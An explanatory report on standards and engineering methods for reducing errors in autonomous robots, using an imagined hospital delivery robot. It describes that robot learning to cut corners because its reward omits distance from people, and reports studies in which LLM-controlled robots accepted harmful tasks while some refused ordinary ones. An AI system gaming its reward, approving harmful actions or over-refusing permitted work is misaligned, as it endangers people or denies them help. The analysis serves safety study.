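# Ethical standards and engineering practices for reducing errors in autonomous robots

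## What counts as an error in a robot, and what a standard can do about it

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out physically, without a person commanding each step. Examples include driverless cars and some of the machines that explore space, help dismantle old nuclear plants or fetch things around a house. All of them sometimes do the wrong thing, because a part breaks, a programmer has made a mistake, someone asks the robot to do more than it can, or the robot has learned something its makers didn't mean to teach it. Engineers use written standards to make such errors rarer and less harmful. How much a standard can achieve depends on what goes wrong inside the robot, and when.

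### Autonomous and automated machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines a robot in its robotics vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" (ISO, 2021). "Actuated" means moved by motors or similar devices. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. ISO (2025) kept both definitions in a draft of the next edition, which ISO says is in its enquiry phase with the member bodies.

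The words "a degree" leave the lower boundary open. The draft uses a separate term, automated guided vehicle, for a platform that follows a predetermined path along markers, and a different ISO committee writes the standards for it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper line. Its example of an automated system is a driverless underground train, which may respond differently to different inputs but cannot deviate from its rules. An autonomous robot makes independent decisions, which according to the paper usually leads it to learn and modify itself over time. ISO's definition is broader and does not require learning. It is more useful for a study of errors because a robot that doesn't learn can still make bad decisions.

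Autonomy also comes in levels. Van Lier and colleagues describe the lower end as a person setting the goal and the robot finding a way to reach it. At higher levels, the robot sets its own sub-goals, and at the top it keeps acquiring new skills throughout its working life. Developers mostly build robots for a specific purpose, so the lower levels matter most in practice. Even at those levels, autonomy makes a robot's behaviour harder to predict, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) point out in their research workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

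### From fault to failure

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot to carry medicines and samples along corridors full of patients, beds and visitors. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper, a build that ISO calls a mobile manipulator. The robot and all the figures given for it are imaginary.

In everyday speech, "fault", "error" and "failure" mean much the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, separated them in 2004. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. A fault does not always lead to a failure. It is dormant until it produces an error, and many errors are never visible outside the system.

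The first example is a memory fault. A robot's computer stores the distance to the nearest obstacle, in centimetres, as eight binary digits, which can represent any whole number from 0 to 255. The memory cell holding the digit worth 128 has worn out and always returns a 1. That digit should be 1 anyway while the nearest obstacle is at least 128 centimetres away, so the fault can lie dormant for weeks. Then somebody parks a bed in the corridor. When the bed is 100 centimetres away, the computer reads 228, and this wrong number is the error. The robot fails only if it drives straight on and hits the bed. If it turns into a side room first, nobody learns of the error.

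The chain also continues from one system to the next, because Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the system that contains it. The memory cell's failure is a fault in the robot, and the robot's failure is a fault in the hospital's system for getting medicines to wards.

In the second case nothing has broken. The gripper holds an object by squeezing it, and the heaviest mass it can hold still is roughly

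m = 2μF / g

where F is the force of each finger, μ is the friction coefficient between finger and object, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a force of 30 newtons and a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is about 2.4 kilograms. A nurse asks for a three-kilogram box of saline. The robot closes its fingers, its software marks the box as secured, and the box slides out onto the floor.

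What counts as the fault is less obvious here. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. On that view, the nurse's request is the external fault and the missing weight check is the vulnerability. The choice of which to blame matters in practice because blaming the request leads to training for nurses, while blaming the missing check leads to a change in the software.

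### How a robot learns, and a third failure

The third failure comes from learning. Programmers can write a robot's behaviour as explicit rules, or they can let the robot learn a policy, which turns what it senses into actions. Farrell and colleagues call the choice a compromise because explicit rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learning typically works better as problems grow. A learned policy usually consists of many numbers that training adjusts.

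One way to train a robot is by demonstration. Staff steer it down the corridor many times while a computer records the sensor readings and what the person did. A training program then adjusts the policy until it produces much the same steering from the same readings. This differs from the older practice that ISO calls teach programming, in which a person may move the arm by hand to the desired positions and the robot later returns to them. A robot that learns from demonstrations has to generalise to situations nobody showed it, and it will copy what the demonstrators do, including their bad habits.

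Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, needs no demonstrator. The developer defines a numerical reward, and the robot tries different actions until it finds a policy that maximizes the total reward. Van Lier and colleagues describe the reward as a proxy for the task. Nobody can write down everything they want from a delivery robot, so developers reward something measurable that usually accompanies what they want.

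Trial and error among real patients would be slow and dangerous, so developers can do much of it in simulation, using a software copy of the robot and its surroundings where a collision does no damage. However, the robot cannot learn anything the simulation leaves out. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that tested a robotic arm for catching space debris both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

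Suppose that the hospital robot learned by trial and error in a simulated corridor, with a reward that deducts one point for every second of travel and 500 points for every collision. In the simulation, cutting a corner close to the wall saves two seconds but causes a collision once in a thousand corners, while a wide turn never does. The expected penalty for cutting is 500/1000, or half a point, against a gain of two, so the robot learns to cut. It would do so at any collision rate below 2/500, or 0.4 per cent. A robot that takes 200 corners a day at the simulated rate will hit someone about every five days. The reward deducts no points for a near miss, even one that frightens someone.

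The chain still applies. The fault is in the reward, which lacks any term for distance from people, and it lies dormant while the corridors are empty. When a patient is standing just round the corner, the robot plans a path that passes far too close, and that plan is the error. The failure is the moment when it brushes past her. Suppose, though, that the hospital's written specification mentioned only collisions. The robot has then done everything the document asked. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this, because they define failure against what the system is for, and the written description of that purpose can itself be faulty. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. Learned behaviour makes this awkward case a common one, since the reward is a kind of specification and is nearly always incomplete. (It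 is only one of several kinds of error that learning can produce.)

### Computing ability and functional capacity

The first two failures show different shortfalls. Computing ability is the capacity of the robot's hardware and software to produce correct outputs in time. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures from timing failures. The worn memory cell caused a content failure by giving a wrong number, but a correct number can do as much damage if it arrives late. A robot moving at one metre per second travels another 30 centimetres if its stop command comes 0.3 seconds late.

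Functional capacity is what a robot can do, how reliably, and under which conditions. A capacity figure is of little use without its conditions, because a gripper that can hold a 2.4-kilogram box at a friction coefficient of 0.4 can hold only 1.2 kilograms if the box is damp and the coefficient falls to 0.2. ISO includes the conditions in its definition of "rated load", which is the largest load that a robot can take without any loss of specified performance in its normal operating conditions, which the manufacturer has to state.

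The robot that cuts corners may have a computer that works correctly and on time, and may steer precisely along the path it has chosen. A developer who checked only these two things would pass it.

### What a standard is, and who writes it

*What is a standard*, a page from the British national standards body BSI, defines a standard as "an agreed way of doing something". Those who agree on it include manufacturers, buyers, trade associations, users and regulators. ISO develops its standards through technical committees, and Committee 299 covers robotics. Any national body interested in a subject has the right to a seat on its committee, and governmental and non-governmental organisations also take part. Outsiders can comment too. Standards bodies that follow the World Trade Organization's code of good practice allow 60 days for comments before adopting a standard, according to the International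 Trade Administration, a US government agency.

Some standards, like the robotics vocabulary, only define terms, so that a hospital and a manufacturer mean the same thing by "rated load". A development standard sets out what developers must or should do, test and record while they build a robot. Compliance is voluntary, so even "must" binds only those who have chosen to follow the standard.

Standards are voluntary, but governments make laws, and a company that sells robots has to obey them whether it agrees or not. Laws and standards often overlap, though. A regulation may state a general aim, such as protecting health, and then refer to a standard for the technical detail or copy its text, which can make the standard compulsory.

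A code of ethics sets out principles for people in a profession. *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper from the UK-RAS Network, a British group of robotics researchers, cites the joint statement of the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering, under which engineers should hold the health and safety of others paramount and draw attention to hazards. An engineer could not test a robot against these principles. ISO's draft vocabulary, by contrast, defines "reduced speed" for a robot arm as no more than 250 millimetres per second, a limit that anyone can check by measuring the arm's speed.

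### Four ways a standard could lower errors

A standard changes a robot only by changing what its developers and operators do. According to Avižienis and colleagues, assessors examine the methods that developers used, and sometimes grade them, because nobody can check every assumption about a complex system against reality. For some properties, such as safety with respect to accidental design mistakes, there is also no accepted way to calculate a meaningful probability.

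A standard can act before a fault exists by requiring developers to break software into separate modules, or to use programming languages that reject certain mistakes automatically. For the hospital robot, the most valuable requirement might be to specify, before designing the reward, how close the robot may come to a person. This kind of prevention works only for hazards that someone has thought of.

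A standard can also require tests that find faults before release. A tester could hand the robot wet and dry boxes of increasing weight, or deliberately corrupt a value in its memory, a technique called fault injection. The debris-catching project used fault injection, and separate monitoring programs detected the injected faults. But testing every possible input is generally impractical. A corridor can present more combinations of people, beds, light and floor than any test programme could cover, so a robot that passes every test can still have faults.

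A standard can require measures that limit the effects of the faults that remain. A memory check each time the robot starts would catch the worn cell. A second computer of the same design would also help, since hardware components tend to fail independently and a disagreement between the two computers can trigger a stop. The second computer would not help against the learned habit, because both computers run the same policy and would issue the same command to cut the corner. Avižienis and colleagues make the general point that duplicates do not protect against a reproducible design fault, for which the second channel needs a separate design. A simple device that measures the distance to people and slows the robot, regardless of the policy's output, would meet that condition.

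Finally, a standard can require records, so that engineers can improve later designs. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of circumstances that engineers struggle to reproduce. A log of what the robot sensed and decided in the seconds before a failure may be the only way to find the cause. For the robot that cuts corners, the log should include near misses, which are far more frequent than collisions and would otherwise go uncounted. Avižienis and colleagues treat such recording as part of prevention, and their fourth method is forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. This section treats recording separately because it is how operators can discover that the specification was wrong.

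### Why errors are also an ethical matter

For a simple robot with well-understood safety mechanisms, all this could be treated as quality control, and the UK-RAS Network thinks ordinary engineering ethics is probably enough. The ethical questions get harder when a machine takes over decisions that people used to make. A porter who pushes a trolley round a corner too fast answers for it himself, but when a robot does the same, one person chose its reward, another decided to put it in that corridor, and the patient had no say in either decision.

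An error rate also does not show who is harmed by the errors. The hospital saves two seconds at every corner, while the collisions mostly harm people who cannot step aside quickly. The UK-RAS Network says that a driverless car trained on images that under-represent some ethnic groups may be more likely to fail to recognise members of those groups as people. The total number of accidents could fall even as the risk to those groups rose. Such concerns motivate documents such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots.

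Developers also cannot avoid the question by removing every error. van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground, where some child will eventually fall and the builder's job is to make falls rare and the ground soft. Safety also means giving up some of the other things people want. A delivery robot that stops whenever anyone comes within three metres will rarely hurt a person in a corridor, but on a busy afternoon it will almost never deliver medicine on time.

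## Ethical standards for the design of robots

The hospital robot brushed past a patient because nobody had specified how much room it should leave her. The British guide BS 8611 gives developers a procedure for finding such omissions before a robot is used on a ward. BSI first published it in 2016, and according to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, it was the world's first published ethical standard in robotics.

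An ethical hazard is a possible source of psychological, social, environmental or physical harm. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) lists deception, addiction and the loss of trust, privacy and jobs among the social hazards that the guide covers. Physical hazards also count as ethical hazards, because a machine that might hit people frightens them.

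BS 8611 is only guidance, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it, as the trade site MachineBuilding.net explains in its summary of the first edition, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). A hospital therefore can't ask for a certificate, but it can require the supplier's risk assessment as a condition of the contract. The assessment is probably more useful, because a certificate would not show which hazards the supplier had considered.

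BSI revised the guide in 2023. *BS 8611:2023* (2023) lists changes to Table 1, Clause 5 (general ethical guidelines) and Clause 7 (checking the result), all intended to help users identify ethical risks. The list doesn't mention the advice on learning robots, so that advice probably remains, though BSI also renumbered parts of the text. BSI's proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, cites new types of robot as the reason for it. The proposal also warns that the suggested remedies may not be enough in every situation.

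### One hazard, step by step

Developers begin by listing the hazards and the groups of people or animals that each one could affect. Each row of the guide's four-page table of examples gives a hazard, the risk it creates, a remedy and a way to check the remedy. In one row, the hazard is a robot that trusts the wrong person, the risk is malicious or inadequate human control, the remedy is a model of appropriate control, and the check combines software verification with expert guidance.

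The hospital robot that cuts blind corners would need another row in the table. The hazard is passing too close to someone, and the risks are fear and injury. Listing only "patients" as those affected would be incomplete, because a man with a walking frame can't step aside, a woman with poor sight won't see the robot coming, a confused patient may take it for an intruder, and a visitor may have a guide dog.

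The next step is to estimate the risk, in words or in numbers. Suppose that observers find the robot passing within 80 centimetres of somebody at one corner in 50. At 200 corners a day that makes four close passes a day, or about twenty for every collision. Most of them do no lasting harm. But a patient who is supposed to walk the corridor after a hip operation, and stops because of the robot, will recover more slowly, and she will never appear in the collision statistics. (BSI's general benchmark is that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a person doing the same thing.)

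Then comes the design. BSI recommends designing the hazard out where that is practicable, and otherwise protecting people from it, until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Sending the robot through a service corridor with no patients in it would remove the hazard completely. If the hospital has no such corridor, the developer could try to correct the reward. In the original version, cutting a corner gains the robot two points in time and costs it half a point in expected collisions. Let the developer also deduct P points for every pass within 80 centimetres of a person. Cutting corners stops paying when

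0.5 + P/50 > 2

which means that P must exceed 75. A penalty of 100 looks ample. At night, though, the corridor is almost empty, and both close passes and collisions might be ten times rarer. The condition then becomes 0.05 + P/500 > 2, and P must exceed 975. With a penalty of 100, a robot that can tell night from day will learn to turn wide in the daytime and cut corners at night, when a patient on her way to the toilet is least expecting to meet anyone.

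The developer needs a safeguard that does not depend on what the robot has learned. One option is a separate program that limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second near every corner on its map. The robot may still come too close, but if its stop command takes 0.3 seconds, it will travel nine centimetres in that time instead of the thirty it would travel at one metre per second.

The hospital should also tell people about the remaining risk, perhaps with a sign and a chime. BSI says that some people around a robot cannot read instructions, see warning lamps or hear alarms, and that this must not put them at extra risk. They may be a large share of the people the robot meets on a ward, so a chime can supplement the speed limit but can't replace it.

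Finally, someone has to check that the robot meets its specification (verification) and that the specification meets people's needs (validation). To verify the new behaviour, a tester could put a dummy behind the corner a hundred times, by day and by night, and measure how fast and how close the robot comes. To validate it, the hospital would have to ask patients whether the robot still frightens them. BSI suggests software verification, validation by users, expert guidance, compliance tests, and legal, economic and social assessments. It also recognises that users may give different answers.

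BSI also suggests an "ethical verification system" that monitors the robot's actions independently of its main controller. A robot could have several of these systems, each checking for a different kind of harm, and they could conflict. For example, a safety monitor might require recordings of near misses so that engineers can find out why someone was frightened, while a privacy monitor might block them because they show patients in their nightclothes. The developer would have to decide in advance which monitor takes priority.

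### When identical robots stop being identical

Clause 4.4 of the first edition divides robot learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. For the delivery robot, environmental learning might mean remembering where beds usually stand, and performance enhancement might mean finding the right grip for a wet box. Strategy would cover new ways of doing the job, such as cutting corners. Strategy looks like the riskiest class because it can produce behaviour that no tester has seen, although a robot with a wrong map can also drive into a bed.

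Two robots from the same production line will learn different things if one works among elderly patients and the other on a maternity ward, so they will then pose different risks. BSI therefore recommends that designers and operators be able to identify such changes easily in each robot.

Suppose a hospital has five delivery robots and near misses triple in a month. If each robot keeps a record of when its policy changed, and from what data, an engineer can see that only one robot changed its behaviour, after a run of night shifts. She can restore its earlier policy and check the other four for the same behaviour. Without the records, she has to take all five out of service or guess which one changed.

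The record doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. A night of learning may slightly shift nearly all the numbers in a policy, so comparing the old policy with the new one reveals little about what the robot will do. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with the dummy. Winfield and Jirotka explain that current verification methods typically assume a system that never changes its behaviour, so further learning is likely to invalidate their results. The clause lets an operator identify which robots have outdated test results.

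### Values as requirements, and reasons on request

Thirteen committees of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, compiled more than 100 ethical issues and recommendations in a document called *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to Winfield and Jirotka. Working groups then began to draft standards for some of them.

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. It starts with what people value, rather than with what could go wrong as a hazard assessment does, and turns those values into requirements. To protect a patient's dignity, for example, one requirement might be that the robot never enters a bay with the curtains drawn. This would lead to a more technical requirement that the robot recognise a drawn curtain in dim light at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A team listing hazards could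 easily miss these requirements, since people don't usually think of a curtain as dangerous. The robot needs no concept of dignity to meet them. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues) calls such a machine an implicit ethical agent, meaning that its designers have built it to avoid unethical outcomes.

IEEE 7001-2021, whose development Alan Winfield led, concerns transparency. Winfield and Jirotka, writing while it was still a draft, describe measurable and testable levels of transparency for several groups, including users, certification agencies and accident investigators. The groups need different things. A nurse may only want to know why the robot has stopped outside her ward, while an investigator wants the sensor readings from the seconds before a collision. Developers can use the levels to assess their own robots during development. (Another standard in the series, IEEE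 7009, covers fail-safe design.)

Transparency can help prevent a robot from repeating an error, although it doesn't prevent the first one. Winfield and Jirotka argue that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a decision, especially a harmful one. They propose an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They say this would make the reason for a decision easier to find, but wouldn't guarantee finding it. If the robot's policy is a neural network, investigators may know exactly what the robot sensed before an error and still not know why it acted as it did.

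### A robot that dithered

All of these standards leave the ethical reasoning to people, whose decisions the robot then carries out. Some researchers have tried to build robots that can themselves take people's safety into account. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one such attempt using the e-puck, a small wheeled robot.

The robot, an e-puck, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres without falling into a hole 60 centimetres square. The hole was virtual, and a motion-tracking system gave the robot its own position and every other robot's. A second e-puck, which stood in for a human, drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole.

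Every half-second, a simulator on a nearby laptop played out about 30 possible next moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and the software rated how dangerous each move would be for both robots. In the paper's simplified example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the "human" scores 10. If it turns into the human's path, they collide and both score 4. When every move leaves the human equally safe, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the move least dangerous for the human, which here is the collision.

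On its own, the ethical robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was heading for the hole, it always left its route to intercept and deflect that robot. The researchers then added a third robot, so that two robots approached the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of cases and both in 9 per cent. It saved neither in about 14 runs. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, described one of these runs as showing "really great dithering".

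The rescuer dithered because nothing in the software favoured either robot, so it tried to reach both at once and ran out of time. The simulator also restarted every half-second, with no memory of the previous choice. When the rescuer did succeed, it was because the robots had started at slightly different moments or positions and one happened to register as in danger first.

The software worked as its designers intended but had no instruction for a tie, so its failure does not show that machines can't handle dilemmas. Almost any rule would probably have done better, even a coin toss whose result the robot had to stick to. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Tests with only one endangered robot at a time would not have revealed the problem.

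The experiment was also much easier for the robot than a hospital would be, because the "humans" moved in nearly straight lines and the tracking system detected them. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to recognise that a person is at risk, and that an elderly, frail person is at greater risk than a fit one. They counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. The method also suits some kinds of ethics better than others. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* explains that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

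Some critics object that these robots aren't ethical, only safe in a broader sense, which they call "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues reply that pulling a distracted child back from a hole is both a safety measure and a moral act, and that the robot embodies its designers' good intentions. The distinction matters little for reducing errors, because preventing a fall helps a patient whichever term is used.

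### Robots that take orders in plain language

Engineers can list the ways a robot might fall into a hole, but listing everything someone might ask it to do is much harder. Developers increasingly control robots with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so that users can say what they want. The robot then has to determine which requests to refuse.

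In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how four chatbots available in December 2023 judged harmful tasks for a robot. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, and gave it a mix of ordinary tasks, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful ones, such as theft and blackmail. The chatbot had to rate how feasible each task was and, in one version of the prompt, whether it was acceptable. Four of the harmful tasks were also impossible to do properly, such as identifying criminals by their appearance.

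| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

(The last column combines both versions of the prompt.)

The researchers had decided beforehand that a single failure of any kind would make a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot, and by that standard all four models failed. The middle column is the least convincing evidence because Azeem and colleagues treat "feasible" as a form of approval. A robot with arms can pick up someone else's credit cards, so a model that rates this as feasible is accurate. The first column is more worrying because all four models accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid without permission, which for many wheelchair users is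 like losing their legs.

The failures also depended on wording. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation" when the prompt used those words, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. People who want a robot to do something terrible are unlikely to name it plainly. Simply asking about acceptability reduced the share of tasks that the models got wrong from roughly a fifth to an eighth. The stricter models wrongly refused some ordinary tasks, while ChatGPT and HuggingChat, which made the most mistakes overall, never did.

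The team tested separately for discrimination by changing only the description of a person in a sentence. When a robot needed help to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 almost always chose to ask a non-disabled person, even when the disability was irrelevant to cooking. In another task, a model predicted that a "Gypsy" would have a dirty room but did not predict this for a "Romani" person, although the words refer to the same people. Because no robot moved in any of these tests and the researchers ran each safety prompt only once, the results show what a model might tell a robot to do, but not how often a robot would do it.

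Google DeepMind researchers built a larger test, the ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to cover common-sense rules that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. The researchers started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. A model then wrote good and bad instructions to go with it. Other questions came from injury reports from American hospitals. The evaluation set has 2,273 actions or instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable.

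The researchers also tested whether a written "constitution" would help. This is a list of rules that the developer puts at the beginning of the model's prompt, and the model must judge whether an instruction breaks any of them. With the best constitution, which a model had generated from data, the tested model's judgements matched the human labels 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with no constitution or one that people had written. They still differed from the labels in about one case in six. The figure isn't an accident rate, and it doesn't distinguish between accepting a dangerous instruction and refusing a harmless one.

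Some of the improvement came from a procedure for repairing rules. A model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer, amends the rule, and repeats this until it can't find another. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid life-saving surgery, so the model added an exception for minimising harm. These kinds of amendments raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

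Developers have since replaced the chatbots of 2023, and the ASIMOV results date from March 2025, so neither set of figures is a good guide to the newest robots. The methods remain more useful, since Google DeepMind released its data and anyone can put the same questions to a newer model.

### Are ethical requirements too vague to check?

Unless "treat patients with respect" is defined precisely, nobody can show that a robot has failed to do it, and a manufacturer can advertise that its robot does so without being proved wrong. BSI acknowledges in BS 8611 that an ethical risk assessment needs a precise ethical specification, which may be difficult to obtain.

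Context makes it more difficult to test whether a robot refuses harmful tasks. One of the harmful tasks used by Azeem and colleagues was to take a photo to somebody, say that everything will be safe if they put $200 in the robot's hand, and come back afterwards. This sounds like blackmail in an office, but the researchers point out that it could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. A test that rewards the robot for refusing in the office would give the wrong result in the gallery.

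The usual reply is that developers can test particular hazards rather than respect as a whole, and the examples above suggest that this works fairly well. They can measure whether the robot stays 80 centimetres away from a dummy, swap one word in a sentence to see whether the robot's choice changes, or send two people instead of one towards a hole. People also disagree less than the objection implies, at least in some areas. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues report a test in which five ethicists judged the decisions of a program called GenEth. Their agreement with it ranged from 75 to 100 per cent, though five is a small panel. The most contested question was whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change her mind, which people also find hard.

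The reply is right about hazards, but it shifts the difficulty to defining respect. Someone had to decide that respect means a distance of 80 centimetres, and measuring that distance can't show whether the decision was good. Only the patients can judge that, and they may disagree with each other. A robot could pass every test on the list even if most of the ward didn't want it there.

The most specific rule is not always the best one. The amendments that improved agreement in the ASIMOV tests tended to make the rules more general, although "minimise harm" is much harder to check than "do not injure". But Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when the underlying model was instructed to treat good as bad. A short, general rule relies more heavily on the model to interpret it sensibly. This is a reason to keep some narrow prohibitions in a robot that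 takes orders from any passer-by, even if those prohibitions sometimes produce silly results.

Tests of specific hazards are also better at showing that a robot is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Azeem and colleagues say that even a model with no failures on their list would not necessarily be safe in any particular place. Similarly, in the hospital, a hundred good results with the dummy at the corner would not show how the robot behaves in a lift.

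## Requirements on computing: hardware, software and timing

A robot that does well in a test with a dummy can still injure someone if its brakes later fail. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that tries to ensure that protective equipment, such as the circuit that stops a robot, works when needed. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which other standards adapt to particular industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the main definitions from IEC 61508. That document is an unaltered national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on the use of AI in safety systems.

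### From a hazard to a safety level

IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its definition of harm is narrower than the one in BS 8611, covering injury and damage to health, property or the environment, so merely frightening a patient doesn't count. Both standards prefer much the same order of remedies. A safer design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, which functional safety deals with.

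The engineer starts from one hazardous event, such as the delivery robot driving into a patient, and defines a safety function that prevents the event by bringing the robot to a safe state or keeping it there. For this robot, the function could be "stop before touching anyone in the path", and the safe state is standing still. Some robots can't safely just stop. One project that Farrell and colleagues describe uses a drone to inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the drone may lose its signal. Switching off the motors would drop it on whatever is underneath, so the team worked on a function that flies the drone back along its own path and lands it. This function requires sensors, a computer and a battery that still work after something else has gone wrong.

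The engineer then has to decide how dependable the function must be. IEC 61508 expresses this as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The required level depends on how severe the likely injury is, how much time people spend in the robot's way, and how hard it would be for them to get out of it. The same robot could therefore need a higher level among elderly patients than among trained warehouse staff.

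The level in turn limits how often the hardware may fail dangerously, measured in failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the robot unable to stop. If a broken wire makes the robot stop for no reason, engineers call the failure safe, even though the stop could delay a patient's medicine.

Machine builders often use ISO 13849, which grades the safety-related parts of a machine's controls by "performance level", or IEC 62061, which uses safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2026) issued the latest consolidated version of IEC 62061 in March. Its annexes give typical times to a dangerous failure and methods for calculating the result for a whole circuit.

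### Self-tests and second circuits

Suppose the level chosen for the delivery robot permits one dangerous hardware failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its stopping circuit, which consists of a distance sensor, a computer and a brake, fails dangerously once in 500,000 hours (57 years), which is 20 times the permitted rate. A manufacturer with a thousand of these robots running day and night could expect one such failure every three weeks.

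One remedy is for the circuit to test itself. To catch a fault like the worn memory cell that turned 100 centimetres into 228, the computer can store a ninth binary digit with each distance, chosen so that the total number of ones is always even. The number 100 is 01100100 in binary, which has three ones, so the extra digit is 1. When the worn cell turns the leading 0 into a 1, the computer counts five ones, which is odd, and stops the robot. Unlike a memory test at startup, this check covers the readings the robot actually uses, but it misses any fault that changes two digits at once.

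If self-tests catch a share c of the dangerous failures in time, the rate that remains is

(1 − c) × λ

where λ is the original rate, here 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The robot needs c to be at least 95 per cent. Tests that catch 90 per cent would still leave it with twice the permitted rate.

The other remedy is a second circuit that can stop the robot on its own, so that the robot loses its protection only if both circuits fail. If a technician tests both circuits every T hours and repairs any faults, the chance that both fail in the same interval is about (λT)², so the rate per hour is about λ²T. With a test every 1,000 hours, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, 25 times lower than the maximum allowed.

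That figure is unrealistically low, because it is correct only if the circuits fail independently. If they share a housing, one leaking bag of saline could disable both. If five per cent of dangerous failures affect both circuits, the combined rate is at least 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which equals the whole allowance. Adding a third identical circuit in the same housing would hardly reduce the rate, but moving the second one to the other end of the robot might. The mine project analysed such dependent failures, and IEC has added requirements on self-tests and common causes of failure to the hardware part of the coming third edition of IEC 61508.

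A computer that runs a neural network needs the same protection against hardware faults as any other computer. A fault can corrupt the network's memory or the sensor readings it receives, and the result may look like an ordinary bad decision.

### Software that does not wear out

When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures, such as a relay that sticks. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains that their attention moved to systematic failures as software took over these functions. A systematic failure follows from its cause every time, and can be eliminated only by changing the design or the way people make or use the product.

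Suppose a robot's software counts the milliseconds since startup and stores the count in 32 bits. The counter reaches its limit after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days, and restarts from zero. The program accepts a new distance reading only if its timestamp is later than that of the last accepted reading. After the counter restarts, every new reading has an earlier timestamp, so the program discards them all and the robot keeps driving with the last distance it accepted.

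This failure depends on the hospital's habits as much as on the program. If a hospital switches on five robots one morning and leaves them running, all five will go blind at about the same moment seven weeks later. Restarting the robots every Sunday prevents this. A second computer running the same program would fail at the same moment as the first.

For this reason, IEC 61508 regulates software mainly through its development process. The standard's software part sets requirements for each stage, from specification through design, coding and testing to later modifications, and lists techniques for developers to use. They choose techniques according to the "systematic capability" they need, a grade for how well an element's design avoids systematic failures. The draft scope of the third edition, which BSI published for comment, covers any software in a safety system, including its operating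 system and firmware, and any software used to develop one. Development tools matter because a faulty compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault into a correct program.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the main changes to this part. There are new requirements for development tools and for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. Developers will also have to analyse how the software could fail while they are designing its architecture, whereas the previous edition left this to the functional safety assessment. The change seems sensible, since moving a safety check to a separate computer is easy on a drawing and expensive in a finished robot. (The standard leaves most of the protection against hackers to other documents.)

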